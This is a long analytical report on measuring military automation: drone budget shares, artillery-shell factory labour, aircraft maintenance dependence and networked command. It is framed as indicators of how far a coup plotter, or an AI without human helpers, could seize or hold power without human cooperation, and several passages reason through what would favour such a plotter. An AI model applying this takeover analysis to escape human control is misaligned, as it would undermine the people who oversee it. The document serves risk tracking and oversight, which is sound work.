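Steckler identifies eight barriers to military AI, using autonomous drones as his main case. Sorting them by the stage at which they mostly take effect is useful for a tracker.

| Stage | Barriers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From request to appropriation | Political | Congress has blocked Air Force plans to retire an old drone and spend the money on a better one |
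| From appropriation to contract | Bureaucratic | Two offices managed Replicator's Switchblades |
| From contract to delivery | Technical, industrial, testing | US rules against Chinese parts make drones far more expensive to build |
| From delivery to use | Cultural, integration, oversight | Helicopter units left their drones at home |

In 2014 the Army began pairing the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, with Apache attack helicopters. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Some units stopped taking it on combat deployments, but an inventory would still have counted their Shadows until the Army ended the programme in 2025.

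Steckler knows the Shadow case well because he served in one of the squadrons that used it, but his examples don't provide an average delay that a tracker could apply to other programmes. He expects a total war with a rival such as China to reduce most of the barriers. Ukraine cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. Even in a smaller war, a US attack drone called LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year after its maker won a contract in summer 2025. A tripwire that relies on the Fire Scout's seven years could therefore fail in the crisis it was designed for. Calculating separate delays for peace and war would be safer.

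Even after delivery, the force changes more slowly than the purchases do:

**Next year's force = this year's force + deliveries − retirements − losses**

Suppose an air force has 1,000 aircraft, 50 of them uncrewed. Each year it buys 20 crewed and 20 uncrewed aircraft and retires 40 crewed ones. Although half of its purchases are uncrewed, only 15% of its fleet (150 aircraft) is uncrewed after five years. Attack drones that destroy themselves need a separate count, because a month of fighting may use up a large purchase.

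### The new portfolio manager

On 1 July 2026 the Pentagon announced that one official would oversee its uncrewed systems and report directly to the deputy secretary. The Department of War's founding memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), gives the official authority over small and medium drones, uncrewed ground vehicles, most uncrewed vessels, autonomy software and counter-drone systems. The official can direct changes to the services' budget requests and move money between programmes, but cannot command forces in operations.

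This could make the budget lines much easier to trace. Within 90 days of taking office, the manager has to list every existing programme in the portfolio, with its cost, schedule and staff. Anyone tracking the uncrewed share needs almost exactly this list, and it would have prevented much of the confusion over Replicator. But the memo doesn't require anyone to publish the list, and it lets the manager classify information about the portfolio, so the change may help only the Pentagon to follow its spending.

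The list would also leave out some of the most expensive programmes. The memo excludes current major acquisition programmes, although the official announcement, reprinted in Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), refers to oversight of "all unmanned activities" and their funding. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* names the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the MQ-25 tanker, the MQ-4 surveillance drone and the Navy's medium uncrewed ship among the exclusions. The other two uncrewed aircraft in the weapons book, the Reaper and the Gray Eagle, are too large for the drone classes the manager controls. An outsider who treated the portfolio as the whole uncrewed force would miss nearly all of the $6.2 billion in those six entries.

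In August the Department of the Navy (2026) appointed its own similar manager, who is supposed to work with the Pentagon's. If both offices publish totals, anyone tracking them will have to check for programmes counted in both.

### Scharre's 1% and Milley's third

In his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre said that AI made up about 1% of the US defence budget. The 2027 request includes $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure and $2.9 billion for other AI projects, together 3.4% of the total. All of this AI funding depends on the reconciliation law, so Scharre's figure may remain closer to what the Pentagon spends.

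Spending on AI is a poor measure of automation because the software that makes a weapon more autonomous can be very cheap. Steckler reports that a Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. Fitting them to a million drones would cost $300 million, or 0.02% of the Pentagon's request. Conversely, a large data centre might be used only to process payrolls.

Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, has forecast that up to a third of advanced armed forces could be robotic by 2039. Whether that is a bold forecast depends on whether we count aircraft or money. Uncrewed aircraft already make up far more than a third of the aircraft in the worked example's four lines. The uncrewed share of US spending would be 5.1% in 2027 if Congress approved everything, or about 2% of the regular budget if it rejected the reconciliation money. To reach a third by 2039,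 that share would have to grow by 17% a year from the higher figure or about 25% a year from the lower one. The force itself would take longer to reach a third because old equipment stays in service for decades.

### Uncrewed but under human control

These shares can include remotely operated systems as well as autonomous ones, and the most serious mistake in reading them is to treat all uncrewed systems as autonomous. The Pentagon's total combines both kinds. The drone dominance fund includes money to train operators, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. An army could replace all its crewed vehicles and aircraft with remotely operated ones and still have a person decide on every shot.

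The great majority of drones still needed at least one human pilot in August 2026. Steckler wrote on 10 August that all uncrewed systems did, but the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July apparently did not need one, and no budget line would have shown that.

The uncrewed share is still relevant to takeover risk, because a drone's remote pilot is easier to replace with software than a fighter jet's pilot. A tracker should therefore combine the share with the autonomy ratings of individual weapons. Suppose that 40% of a force's armed units are uncrewed, that a quarter of those have the hardware to choose targets, and that a tenth of that quarter also have the software. Then 1% of the force can already choose targets without a person, and another 9% could do so after a software update.

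## Measuring how far weapons production still needs workers

An automated force still needs ammunition, and a large war uses it much faster than factories replace it. Altman (2026) reports in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* that the United States has drawn more than 3.6 million 155 mm artillery shells from its stocks since Russia invaded Ukraine. At the March 2026 rate of 36,000 a month, American factories would need more than eight years to replace them. An army firing a hypothetical 3,000 shells a day would use up a month's output in 12 days. Attack drones that destroy themselves are also ammunition, so a force built around them would have the same problem.

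A brief coup could use weapons already in depots, so the need for factory workers is mainly an obstacle to holding power for long and to building up weapons in secret.

### Four measures

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | Hours worked ÷ usable units produced in the same period |
| Automated share of steps | Steps that need no person ÷ all steps |
| Longest unattended run | The longest time a line has kept producing usable units with nobody intervening |
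| Time to stop | The time between the workers' departure and the last usable unit |

If each step of production depends on the one before, a tracker can estimate the time to stop as follows:

**T = the smallest value of (t + b) among the essential steps**

Here t is how long a step keeps working without people, and b is how long parts that have already passed that step can supply the later ones. Deliveries count as steps. If people do the forging by hand, t for forging is zero, but a four-day stock of forged parts would keep output going for four days unless another step stopped sooner.

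The time a factory takes to stop without workers (T) comes closest to the human-removal test, which measures how much output a function would lose without people. If the factory works at its normal rate until it stops, the share of output lost (D) is 1 − T ÷ period. For a factory that stops after three days, D is 0.9 over a 30-day month.

The other measures are easier to observe but narrower. Labour hours include time when workers are present but have nothing to do. The share of steps counts trivial and vital steps equally. A long unattended run may depend on people outside the line, such as a day shift that loads enough steel for the machines to work all night. The time production would take to stop without workers usually has to be estimated. Strikes provide some evidence, though managers and suppliers usually keep working.

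The number of robots per worker is a popular measure of automation, but it can be badly misleading. A plant with 50 robots and 100 workers has half a robot per worker. If its machines don't work and the owner lays off 80 people, the ratio rises to 2.5 even though the plant produces nothing. The ratio also doesn't count conveyors and purpose-built presses, which may replace more labour than robots do.

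### One shell from steel bar to gun

The M795, a standard American 155 mm shell, starts as a steel bar. *Scranton, PA-More than Just "The Electric City"* (Loebach, 2010) describes how the Scranton Army Ammunition Plant in Pennsylvania turns the bar into a shell body. Saws cut it into pieces weighing about 50 kilograms, and a furnace heats them until they glow. A robot then moves each piece through three forging steps. The first press makes a short cylinder with a dent in the top, the second deepens the dent into a hole, and the third stretches the cylinder and thins its walls.

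*Scranton AAP Manufactures Projectiles to Enhance Munitions Readiness* (Lopez, 2019) reports that the shell body cools for four hours on an underground conveyor. Lathes cut it close to its final size, another press forms the pointed nose, and heating and quenching harden the steel. After a final cut and a coat of paint, the body goes to a second plant, where TNT is poured in and sets. That plant ships the shell with a lifting plug in its nose. At the gun, a soldier replaces the plug with a fuze, the device that sets off the explosive.

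| Stage | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Forging | Heat, move and press the steel | Measure samples with calipers |
| Machining | Cut, harden and paint the body, and weld on a copper band | Prepare the body for the welding machine |
| Filling | Most or all of the process at the newest plant | Clean and move empty bodies at an older plant, operate the line at both |
| Fuzing | Nothing at the gun | Fit the fuze |
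| Inspection | Scan the steel with ultrasound and take X-rays | Check each stage and read the X-rays |
| Transport | Carry parts on conveyors inside the plant | Drive forklifts and trucks |

The newest plant in the table, in Camden, Arkansas, opened in April 2025. General Dynamics, which operates it, intends it to fill 50,000 shells a month. An Army contracting officer who toured the plant told Urbaniak (2025), in *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*, that all the processes were automated, "with very few operators". He was only describing what he saw on the tour, and those few operators may still be essential. In Wheaton (2025), *People and progress*, Brigadier General Dan Duncan, who commands the Army's ammunition plants, says that even a fully automated line for 40 mm ammunition in Iowa relies on human oversight. Duncan also expects that people will always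 have to do some tasks by feel, but this prediction about future machines is weaker evidence than his experience of present ones.

The older plant is also in Iowa. The video *Iowa Army Ammunition Plant employees moving 155mm projectile cases* (Whipple, 2026) shows workers taking empty projectile bodies to the start of the filling process in June 2025. The line dates from the Second World War, and the Army broke ground on an automated replacement in July 2026 (Chambers, 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*). One aim of the replacement is to reduce the handling that operators do now (Axios, 2025, *Army kickstarts plans for huge artillery ammo factory in Iowa*).

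### How many hours a shell takes

In 2023 about 300 people at Scranton produced just over 11,000 shell bodies a month, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). For Camden, Brown (2025) reports 185 new jobs and the planned 50,000 shells a month. If each person works 160 hours a month, the calculation is:

**Scranton: 300 × 160 ÷ 11,000 = 4.4 hours per body**

**Camden: 185 × 160 ÷ 50,000 = 0.6 hours per filled shell**

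The two figures add up to about five hours of work per shell, not counting the fuze. Both are rough. Scranton's hours include some spent on other products, such as mortar rounds. Camden's figure combines promised jobs with promised output, and the plant can't have reached 50,000 shells a month by March 2026, when the Army was getting only 36,000 finished shells a month from all its plants. If 185 people at Camden had filled half of those, each shell would have taken 1.6 hours of work to fill.

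At five hours per shell, making 36,000 shells a month takes 180,000 hours of work, or 1,125 full-time workers. Suppose the work consists of ten half-hour steps and the owner fully automates nine of them. In the remaining step, people carry the empty shell bodies to the filling line, where a day's supply is waiting.

| | All ten steps by hand | Nine steps automated |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share of steps | 0% | 90% |
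| Labour per shell | 5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Workers for 36,000 shells a month | 1,125 | 113 |
| Time to stop | 0 days | 1 day |
| Output lost on day 30 without people | 100% | 100% |

Productivity has risen tenfold, but the factory still depends completely on people, because shells can't be filled with TNT unless someone carries them to the filling line. The share of steps that are automated therefore doesn't show how much output could continue without workers. Even with a full workforce, the slowest stage limits output. In March 2026 three plants were producing a total of about 46,000 shell bodies a month, according to figures in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026), but only 36,000 shells a month were being finished. The filling plants were presumably the tighter constraint.

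Automating the nine steps would reduce the number of people a human plotter has to persuade or coerce from 1,125 to 113, but an AI without human helpers would still get no output after the first day. If the owner then automated the tenth step, the time until production stops might jump from one day to several weeks. D can therefore stay close to 1 for years and then fall suddenly, so labour hours and the share of automated steps give better early warning.

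A tracker should also identify which steps are essential before calculating the time to stop. A regime desperate for ammunition could skip painting and X-ray inspection and accept more duds, but it couldn't skip forging.

### A factory full of robots and no shells

In late 2022 the Army hired General Dynamics to build a plant in Mesquite, Texas, that would make 30,000 shell bodies a month on three lines. The Army said the plant would be highly automated. An early staffing plan in Dallas Innovates' *General Dynamics Selects Mesquite Industrial Park for New Artillery Casings Plant* mentioned 125 to 150 employees. If that many workers could have made 30,000 bodies a month, each body would have taken 40 to 48 minutes of labour, about a sixth of Scranton's figure.

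The plant opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made a single usable shell body. ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* (2026), which draws on interviews with 36 current and former employees of General Dynamics and the government, reports that robot arms caught fire, smashed into other machines and dropped hot steel, and that automated carts got lost. The presses worked only if people regularly hit them with sledgehammers, and even then they misshaped nearly every shell. General Dynamics says the reporting mischaracterises the circumstances, but it did not specify any errors when asked.

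Mesquite is weak evidence that automated shell production can't work. The Pentagon's inspector general, whose report Altman quotes, found that the main problem was adapting machines designed for an older shell, the M107, which is slightly shorter and lighter. The Army accepted an unproven process because the machines, supplied by the Turkish company Repkon, were already available. But Mesquite is very good evidence against measuring automation by the machines installed. The plant had workers, many of them with nothing to do, and produced no usable shells, so its labour hours per usable shell were infinite.

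By August 2026 General Dynamics had laid off or furloughed most of the workers. That would have raised the number of robots per worker. The company was replacing most of the Repkon equipment with traditional machines like those at Scranton, and it expected to start production in 2027. The Army now plans on 20,000 shell bodies a month from two lines. General Dynamics has also brought in Deterrence, a three-year-old company that promises autonomous manufacturing systems but has never had a Pentagon contract. A tracker should record that promise but not count it as automation until the systems produce shells.

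None of the four measures covers remote control of machines, which the former workers also described. They said that Repkon refused to share passwords for important equipment, and that they sometimes saw a machine move and realised someone in Turkey was controlling it. Two of them said that colleagues tore out hardware to cut off the remote access. The Army says it has no evidence of sabotage or spying. A factory that needs few people on site may still depend on people elsewhere, and anyone with remote access might be able to stop or start production. The record for each plant should therefore list who can operate its machines from outside.

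### An autonomous aircraft that people build by hand

Anduril builds the Fury, an uncrewed jet for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, at its Arsenal-1 factory in Ohio. When production began there in March 2026, a manager described the line as "automation-free to start". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) reports that about 30 workers were assembling the first aircraft at 22 stations. Anduril wanted to build 50 a year at first and up to 150 later by adding workers and shifts.

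The company says this is deliberate, because a large robot that installed wings would be hard to adapt if the design changed, whereas people can move to another station. Managers told Breaking Defense (2026) that early production usually shows which tasks to automate, so the line may not stay manual.

If 30 people each working 2,000 hours a year could build 50 aircraft a year, each aircraft would take 1,200 hours of labor, but Anduril hasn't said that 30 people could build that many. It expected to employ 250 people at the site by the end of 2026. If building 50 aircraft a year took all 250, each aircraft would take 10,000 hours. The true figure is probably between the two, because some of the 250 will build other weapons, including cruise missiles. Both estimates leave out most of the work of making the parts. The aircraft has about 5,000 kinds of part and a business-jet engine, and 94%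 of its components are commercially available.

According to Plant Services, Anduril finished the first Ohio-built Fury on 27 July 2026, a month after the Air Force selected the aircraft for production. The company has promised the state 4,008 jobs by 2035 in return for what Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026) calls a massive tax break. Because the tax break gave Anduril a reason to promise many jobs, the number is a poor forecast of how much labour its weapons will need.

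The Fury can fly without a pilot, but if the workers left Arsenal-1, where it is built, production would stop almost immediately. Neither an autonomy rating for the aircraft nor the number of aircraft in the budget would measure how much production depends on workers.

### Where the figures come from

No single source covers a whole weapon, so a tracker has to combine several.

| Source | What it provides | Main gaps |
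|---|---|---|
| Official employment statistics | Jobs and wages by industry | Suppliers in other industries |
| Official productivity series | Output per hour worked | Individual products, since the series usually cover broad industries |
| Company filings and statements | Total staff, investment, planned output | Staff and output at single plants |
| Audit reports | Actual output against the plan | Labour hours, and anything the auditors redact |
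| Robotics industry statistics | Robots installed, and robots per 10,000 employees | Other machinery, and whether the robots work |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs by industry code. Code 332993 covers ammunition other than small arms, including shells, bombs, grenades and mines. Guided missiles have a separate code. Govly (2026) reproduces an Army notice about filling 155 mm shells that lists code 332993. The bureau withholds figures that would reveal a single employer's data. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, doesn't separate ammunition from other metal products.

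Another weakness of productivity series is that they measure output in inflation-adjusted dollars. If the Army switches to a more expensive shell, output per hour may rise even though the number of shells stays the same. A factory can also appear to automate by outsourcing. Suppose a shell takes five hours of labour, two of which go into a part the factory makes itself. If the factory starts buying that part from another company, its own labour per shell falls by 40%, but the same number of people are still needed.

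Companies' statements to investors can be wrong about basic facts. In July 2024 the chief executive of General Dynamics said that Mesquite's first line was "running and producing as we anticipated", but six former workers told ProPublica that it was not producing any usable shells. Privately held companies usually don't file annual reports at all.

Auditors are more reliable on output because they compare deliveries with contracts. *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reported in December 2026 that an inspector general had found that a contractor delivered only 1.5% of the tank rounds due between 2021 and 2026. But audits tend to come years after a problem begins. The Mesquite audit appeared more than two years after the plant opened, and it redacted the examples of technical problems that would have been most useful here.

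All these sources are weakest on suppliers. A TNT plant is classified under explosives, a maker of guidance computers under electronics, and a maker of lathes under machinery. The Army's notice requires the filling contractor to supply its own TNT, so even a filling plant with no workers would stop when its TNT ran out. Paligen Technologies, which Repkon's chief executive co-founded but which says it is wholly separate from Repkon, is still setting up an American TNT factory under a $435 million Army contract.

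The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes tables estimating how many jobs throughout the economy depend on each million dollars of an industry's sales. The estimates include jobs at suppliers, so they can show whether an apparent saving in labour has only moved the work to another industry. But because they use averages for broad industries, they can't identify a single small company that production couldn't continue without.

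Which suppliers matter depends on how long a regime needs to keep producing weapons without workers' cooperation. Explosives and electronic parts go into every weapon, so a factory without deliveries stops when its stores run out, perhaps within weeks. A lathe lasts for years, and a regime could do without the people who build lathes until its own wore out. A tracker can therefore leave out the machine-tool industry when assessing the risk of a coup, but has to include it, along with steel mills and power stations, when assessing whether a regime could rule lastingly without workers' consent. An outsider will never get a complete list of suppliers, so the place to start is with the supplies the factory keeps in the smallest stock.

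## Measuring how far equipment still needs human maintenance

A regime whose weapons factories had stopped could keep using the aircraft, ships and vehicles already in service, but only until they broke down. How long they lasted would depend on how often they failed and how much human maintenance they needed. Aircraft are the easiest to measure because air forces log flights and repairs, and the United States has published some of the results.

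### Hours of work for each hour in the air

The usual measure of this work is maintenance hours per flight hour:

**Maintenance hours per flight hour = hours people spend on maintenance ÷ hours the aircraft fly**

If 100 mechanics each work 150 hours in a month on aircraft that together fly 1,500 hours, the result is 10.

It is hard to decide whose maintenance hours to count. Mechanics in the flying unit do the daily checks and swap broken parts. Depots, which are large central workshops, overhaul whole aircraft and repair the parts that units send them. Contractors may work in both places. Suppose an aircraft needs five hours of unit labour, four of depot labour and two of contractor labour for each hour it flies. A published figure could correctly be 5, 9 or 11 hours, depending on whether it covers unit labour alone, unit and depot labour, or all three.

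A low number of maintenance hours per flight hour can mean that an aircraft needs few repairs or that mechanics can't do them. In early 2022 Defense Daily reported 4.79 hours for the Air Force's version of the F-35 fighter, 7.48 for the Marine Corps' and 7.55 for the Navy's. All three were below the required maximum of nine, yet only 54–59% of the aircraft could fly a mission, and the programme office didn't explain the discrepancy. Defense Daily noted that counting only the work done in military units would lower the figure artificially. A shortage of parts might also lower it, since mechanics spend little time on a jet that is waiting for an engine.

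Cost reports split the labour differently again. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that the Pentagon counts the pay of a unit's own mechanics under "unit-level personnel", together with that of the pilots. The "maintenance" category covers depots and other workshops outside the unit, so it understates the full cost of maintenance by leaving out the people who work on the aircraft every day.

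### How many aircraft work, and how often they fail

The mission capable rate is the percentage of time an aircraft can fly and perform at least one of its missions. For all American F-35s, it fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The full mission capable rate, the percentage of time an aircraft can perform all its missions, fell from 38% to 25%. Air Force officials blamed the latest drop on scarce parts, corrosion and new jets that arrived with unfinished software.

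Published rates for the same aircraft vary with the version, the year and the treatment of depots. For 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years* gives 51.5% for the Air Force's version of the F-35. The Pentagon's inspector general found that all American F-35s together were available 50% of the time that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Watchdog Blames Lockheed for Poor F-35 Maintenance* (2025). The mission capable rate leaves out aircraft in depots. If 20 of 100 jets are in a depot and 40 of the other 80 work, the mission capable rate is 50%, but only 40% of the fleet can fly. The Congressional Budget Office's *Availability and Use of Aircraft in the Air Force and Navy* counts jets in depots and storage as unavailable, so its rates are typically lower than the Pentagon's.

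Averages across aircraft types can also mislead, because they depend on how each type is weighted. For 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine gave every type equal weight and calculated a rate of 67% for the whole Air Force. Air Force Times' *Air Force aircraft readiness plunges to new low, alarming chief* (2025) weighted each type by its number of aircraft and got 62%.

A fleet's average is also a poor guide to the state of a small force that gets priority. *ACC's New Readiness Metric* (Cox, 2026) reports that a squadron sent to war can reach 90% because it gets spare parts first, then fall well below 50% once it is home. A plotter who needed only a few dozen aircraft could favour them in the same way and let the rest of the fleet decay.

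To predict how long aircraft would last without repairs, a tracker needs the mean time between failures:

**Mean time between failures = hours of operation ÷ number of failures**

This also depends on a definition. The Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) counts as critical any failure that makes an F-35 unsafe to fly or prevents it from completing any of its missions. In 2023 all three versions failed more often than their requirements allowed, the Air Force's by a wide margin, and critical repairs took nearly twice the permitted time or more (DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* gives the trends since 2015). Pilots sometimes have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, its 2026 update, warns that the maintenance software can't log these restarts automatically and that pilots underreport them, so some faults go unrecorded. In an aircraft with no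 pilot, software or a remote operator would have to notice the fault and restart the systems.

### The ground crew stays when the pilot leaves

Taking the pilot out of an aircraft removes few of the people needed to operate it. Keeping one Predator or Reaper, both large armed drones, over a target at all times takes four aircraft and about 108 people, according to CSIS's 2021 paper *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*. Of these people, 49 control the mission, usually from the United States, and 59 launch, land and maintain the drones at a base nearer the target. More than half of the 108 are maintainers.

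The total includes 13 pilots and 13 sensor operators, who work in shifts. If software replaced all 26 of them, 82 people would remain. Automating only take-off, landing and taxiing would remove the need for six of the 59 people at the forward base. The Air Force has given these tasks to local crews because satellite signals arrive too late for a remote pilot to land by hand. This arrangement was still in use in December 2024, when a Reaper crashed in the Mediterranean. A local crew had launched it and then passed control to a crew in Missouri, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*.

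The staffing figures suggest that the Reaper takes roughly 12 hours of maintainers' time for each hour on station. At least 55 maintainers, each working 160 hours a month, put in about 105,600 hours a year to keep one drone over the target around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year. The estimate includes time maintainers spend training and waiting, and it excludes flights to and from the target, so it isn't comparable with the F-35's 4.79.

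| Measure | F-35 fighter | Large drones |
|---|---|---|
| Mission capable rate | 44% (all US versions, 2025) | 65% (Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, 2024) |
| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 4.79 to 7.55 (early 2022, may cover units only) | About 12 (Reaper, estimated from 2021 staffing) |

Dividing by flight hours also makes drones look less dependent on human maintenance than they are. CBO's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* found in 2021 that drones fly about twice as many hours a year as crewed surveillance aircraft. If a drone and a crewed aircraft each need 10,000 hours of maintenance a year, but the drone flies 1,000 hours and the crewed aircraft 500, the drone needs 10 hours of maintenance per flight hour and the crewed aircraft 20. Yet the same number of mechanics could ground either aircraft by walking out. People per aircraft is a better measure of that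 leverage, and by that measure the difference nearly disappears. CSIS found that staff costs for each Reaper drone were similar to those for an F-22 fighter.

Some of this staffing comes from rules rather than engineering. In 2018, GAO found that the Navy Department held the Blackjack, a small drone, to maintenance standards designed for larger aircraft, which affected how many people it needed. Changing such rules could reduce the crew without any advance in robotics.

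Small drones need almost no mechanics, but people still have to launch them, as Steckler noted, and this can limit a large attack. If one person needs five minutes to unpack, start and release a drone, launching 1,000 in an hour takes about 83 people. A launcher that opened itself on a radio command would need none of those people, so a tracker should record how each type of drone is launched as well as how it flies.

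### A fleet without mechanics

These measures can be combined into an estimate of how long a fleet stays usable once maintenance stops. If each hour of flight carries the same risk of a failure that grounds the aircraft:

**Usable aircraft = usable aircraft at the start × e^(−h ÷ m)**

Here e is about 2.718, h is the number of hours each working aircraft has flown since maintenance stopped, and m is the mean number of flight hours between grounding failures.

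Suppose a base has 100 drones, 65 of them working on the day the mechanics leave, and a failure grounds a drone every 50 flight hours on average. Also suppose machines refuel and launch the drones, although no large air base can yet do this without people. The failure rate and flying hours are invented.

| Time without maintenance | Usable, flying two hours a day | D at that pace | Usable, flying ten hours a month |
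|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 49 | 0.13 | 62 |
| One month | 20 | 0.42 | 53 |
| Six months | 0 | 0.86 | 20 |

Here, D from the human-removal test is the share of flying hours lost over the whole period, compared with a fleet that mechanics keep at 65 working drones. Without mechanics, a fleet flying two hours a day would lose more than two thirds of its working drones within a month. With less flying, 20 would still work after six months, which might be enough to intimidate a capital city but not to keep a whole country under surveillance.

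For half of the 65 drones to last six months at two flight hours a day, failures that ground a drone would have to be about ten times rarer, or one every 519 flight hours. Anyone tracking automation could use that figure as a threshold for this fleet and measure how quickly its reliability approaches it.

The formula leaves out the extra failures caused by skipping scheduled inspections, the corrosion of parked aircraft, and losses to enemy fire, all of which would shorten the fleet's life. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper* reports that the Air Force's Reaper fleet has shrunk from 182 at the end of fiscal year 2025 to about 135, after losses that included drones shot down or hit on the ground in the war with Iran.

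The table also omits factors that would help the plotter. A critical failure, as the Pentagon defines it, may rule out only one kind of mission. A jet that can't find enemy radars, for example, can still threaten a barracks. A few willing mechanics could also repair some aircraft with parts from broken ones, as mechanics already do with F-35s that haven't flown for a month. The fleet would then shrink much more slowly than the table shows.

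### Drones that nobody repairs

None of these measures works for an attack drone that destroys itself on its first flight. Because the drone never flies again, its maintenance hours are close to zero, and a force that replaced its Reapers with such drones would appear to need hardly any people. It would still depend on people in the factories that make replacements and in the depots that store the drones.

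For these weapons, endurance is the usable stock divided by daily use. Suppose a regime has 10,000 drones in sealed boxes, and 2% of the remaining stock goes bad each month as batteries and other parts age. If no one opens a box for six months, about 8,860 drones would still work, enough to last nearly 18 days at 500 a day. The repairable fleet in the earlier example had no drones left after six months of daily flying, so a plotter who can choose when to act would do better with drones stored in sealed boxes.

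Reusable drones can also spend most of their lives in storage. Human pilots have to fly to stay in practice, which wears out their aircraft. CSIS pointed out that remote operators can do almost all their routine training in simulators, so an air force could in theory store some drones and take them out only for tests and maintenance. Drones flown by software need even fewer practice flights. A large autonomous force could therefore exist with few mechanics and hardly any flying hours, and its maintenance budget would be a poor indicator of its size. Anyone tracking military automation needs to know how many drones are in storage, how long they stay usable there, and whether they can charge and launch themselves.

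### Advice and repair

Armed forces already use machines in maintenance, mostly for individual tasks. The US Air Force's PANDA system predicts which aircraft parts will fail. Wall-climbing robots made by Gecko Robotics inspect the steel of Navy ships. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University built robots for the Air Force that strip old paint from aircraft with lasers. In 2022, the Navy installed a metal 3D printer on the USS Bataan so that sailors could make some spare parts at sea.

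| Task | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Flags a part that is likely to fail | Order and replace the part |
| Inspection | Finds thin or cracked metal | Decide on the repair and carry it out |
| Painting | Strips the old coating | Prepare the aircraft and check the surface |
| Printing | Makes a part | Finish the part and install it |

The laser robot does physical work, but none of these machines returns a broken aircraft to service by itself. In 2021 CSIS said that robots might one day handle routine servicing tasks, but warned that engineers may have to design the aircraft for it. Access panels and connectors designed for robots would therefore be an early sign that an air force expects to need fewer mechanics.

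Maintainers do not always use the advice they could get from data. F-35 officials told GAO that maintainers would wait until parts ran out before ordering more, although the maintainers had data they could have used to predict the best time to order. Software fixes can also be slow to reach equipment. In April 2026, GAO reported that the Army had not finished installing a software update that would address a top maintenance problem with its remotely operated gun mounts and save more than $130 million.

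AI tools that only give repair advice don't let a fleet last longer without people, but they could still weaken the mechanics' leverage. If its trained mechanics refused to work, a regime might have an AI talk loyal soldiers through each repair. That would matter in a coup, though it wouldn't help an AI that had no human helpers.

The figure to collect for repair robots is the share of grounding failures they fix, including the final test, without anyone touching the aircraft. If robots could do that for 90% of failures in the example, a drone would need a person once every 500 flight hours instead of every 50. About 32 of the 65 drones would still work after six months of daily flying, if the robots kept working and the spare parts didn't run out.

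### Figures that have disappeared

Several of the American figures behind these estimates are no longer public. According to Cox, the Air Force stopped releasing mission capable rates after its list for fiscal year 2024, which covers 65 types of aircraft. Its commanders now use a measure based on the number of working aircraft they need each day, and the results are classified. An outsider estimating endurance would most want the break rates and fix rates, which cover how many aircraft need repair and how long the repairs take, but the Air Force closely guards those too.

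In December 2025 Congress stopped requiring the Pentagon to report growth in the cost of operating and supporting its weapons. These reports had shown which systems were becoming much more expensive to keep in service. Of the 36 systems the Pentagon reviewed for 2023 and 2024, 14 passed the threshold for critical growth. Earlier gaps in the public data arose because the Pentagon deemed some information sensitive. GAO had to leave mission capable rates out of the public version of an August 2020 report on military aircraft, and left them out again in *Tactical Aircraft* (2024).

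The F-35 is the main exception, because a law passed for fiscal year 2022 requires GAO to review its upkeep every year, and the June 2026 review still published the rates. The testing office's data on failures and repair times end in 2023, because its 2026 report gave no new reliability figures and referred readers to the previous edition.

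## Measuring how much of a force can be commanded through one network

Maintenance records help show how long a force could act without people, but not who could direct it. A thousand autonomous weapons are much more useful to a plotter if they all accept orders from one system than if a hundred officers each control some of them.

Suppose 100 officers control ten weapons each, and each officer has an independent 10% chance of joining a coup. The plotter can expect about 100 weapons and has practically no chance of getting 500. If one system instead commands all thousand weapons, and the person in charge of it has the same 10% chance of joining, the plotter still gets 100 weapons on average but now has a 10% chance of getting at least 500. Real officers influence one another, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

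Weapons can also be connected without being autonomous. A radio network linking a thousand crewed tanks lets one headquarters order all of them to move, but each tank moves only if its crew obeys. A tracker should therefore record connection and autonomy separately, then look for weapons that rate highly on both.

### Four degrees of connection

| Degree | What the network carries | Who can still refuse |
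|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Maps, positions, video | Everyone, since nobody has received an order |
| Advice | Suggested targets and plans | The commander who receives it |
| Orders | Instructions to people in the units | The crew |
| Direct control | Commands that a weapon carries out by itself | Nobody at the weapon |

One product can cover several of these degrees. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the Pentagon's targeting platform, built by the software company Palantir, puts many data feeds on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources. The software also gives advice by flagging possible targets and ranking the aircraft or weapons that could strike them, based on time, distance and fuel. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then orders the strike from the same screen.

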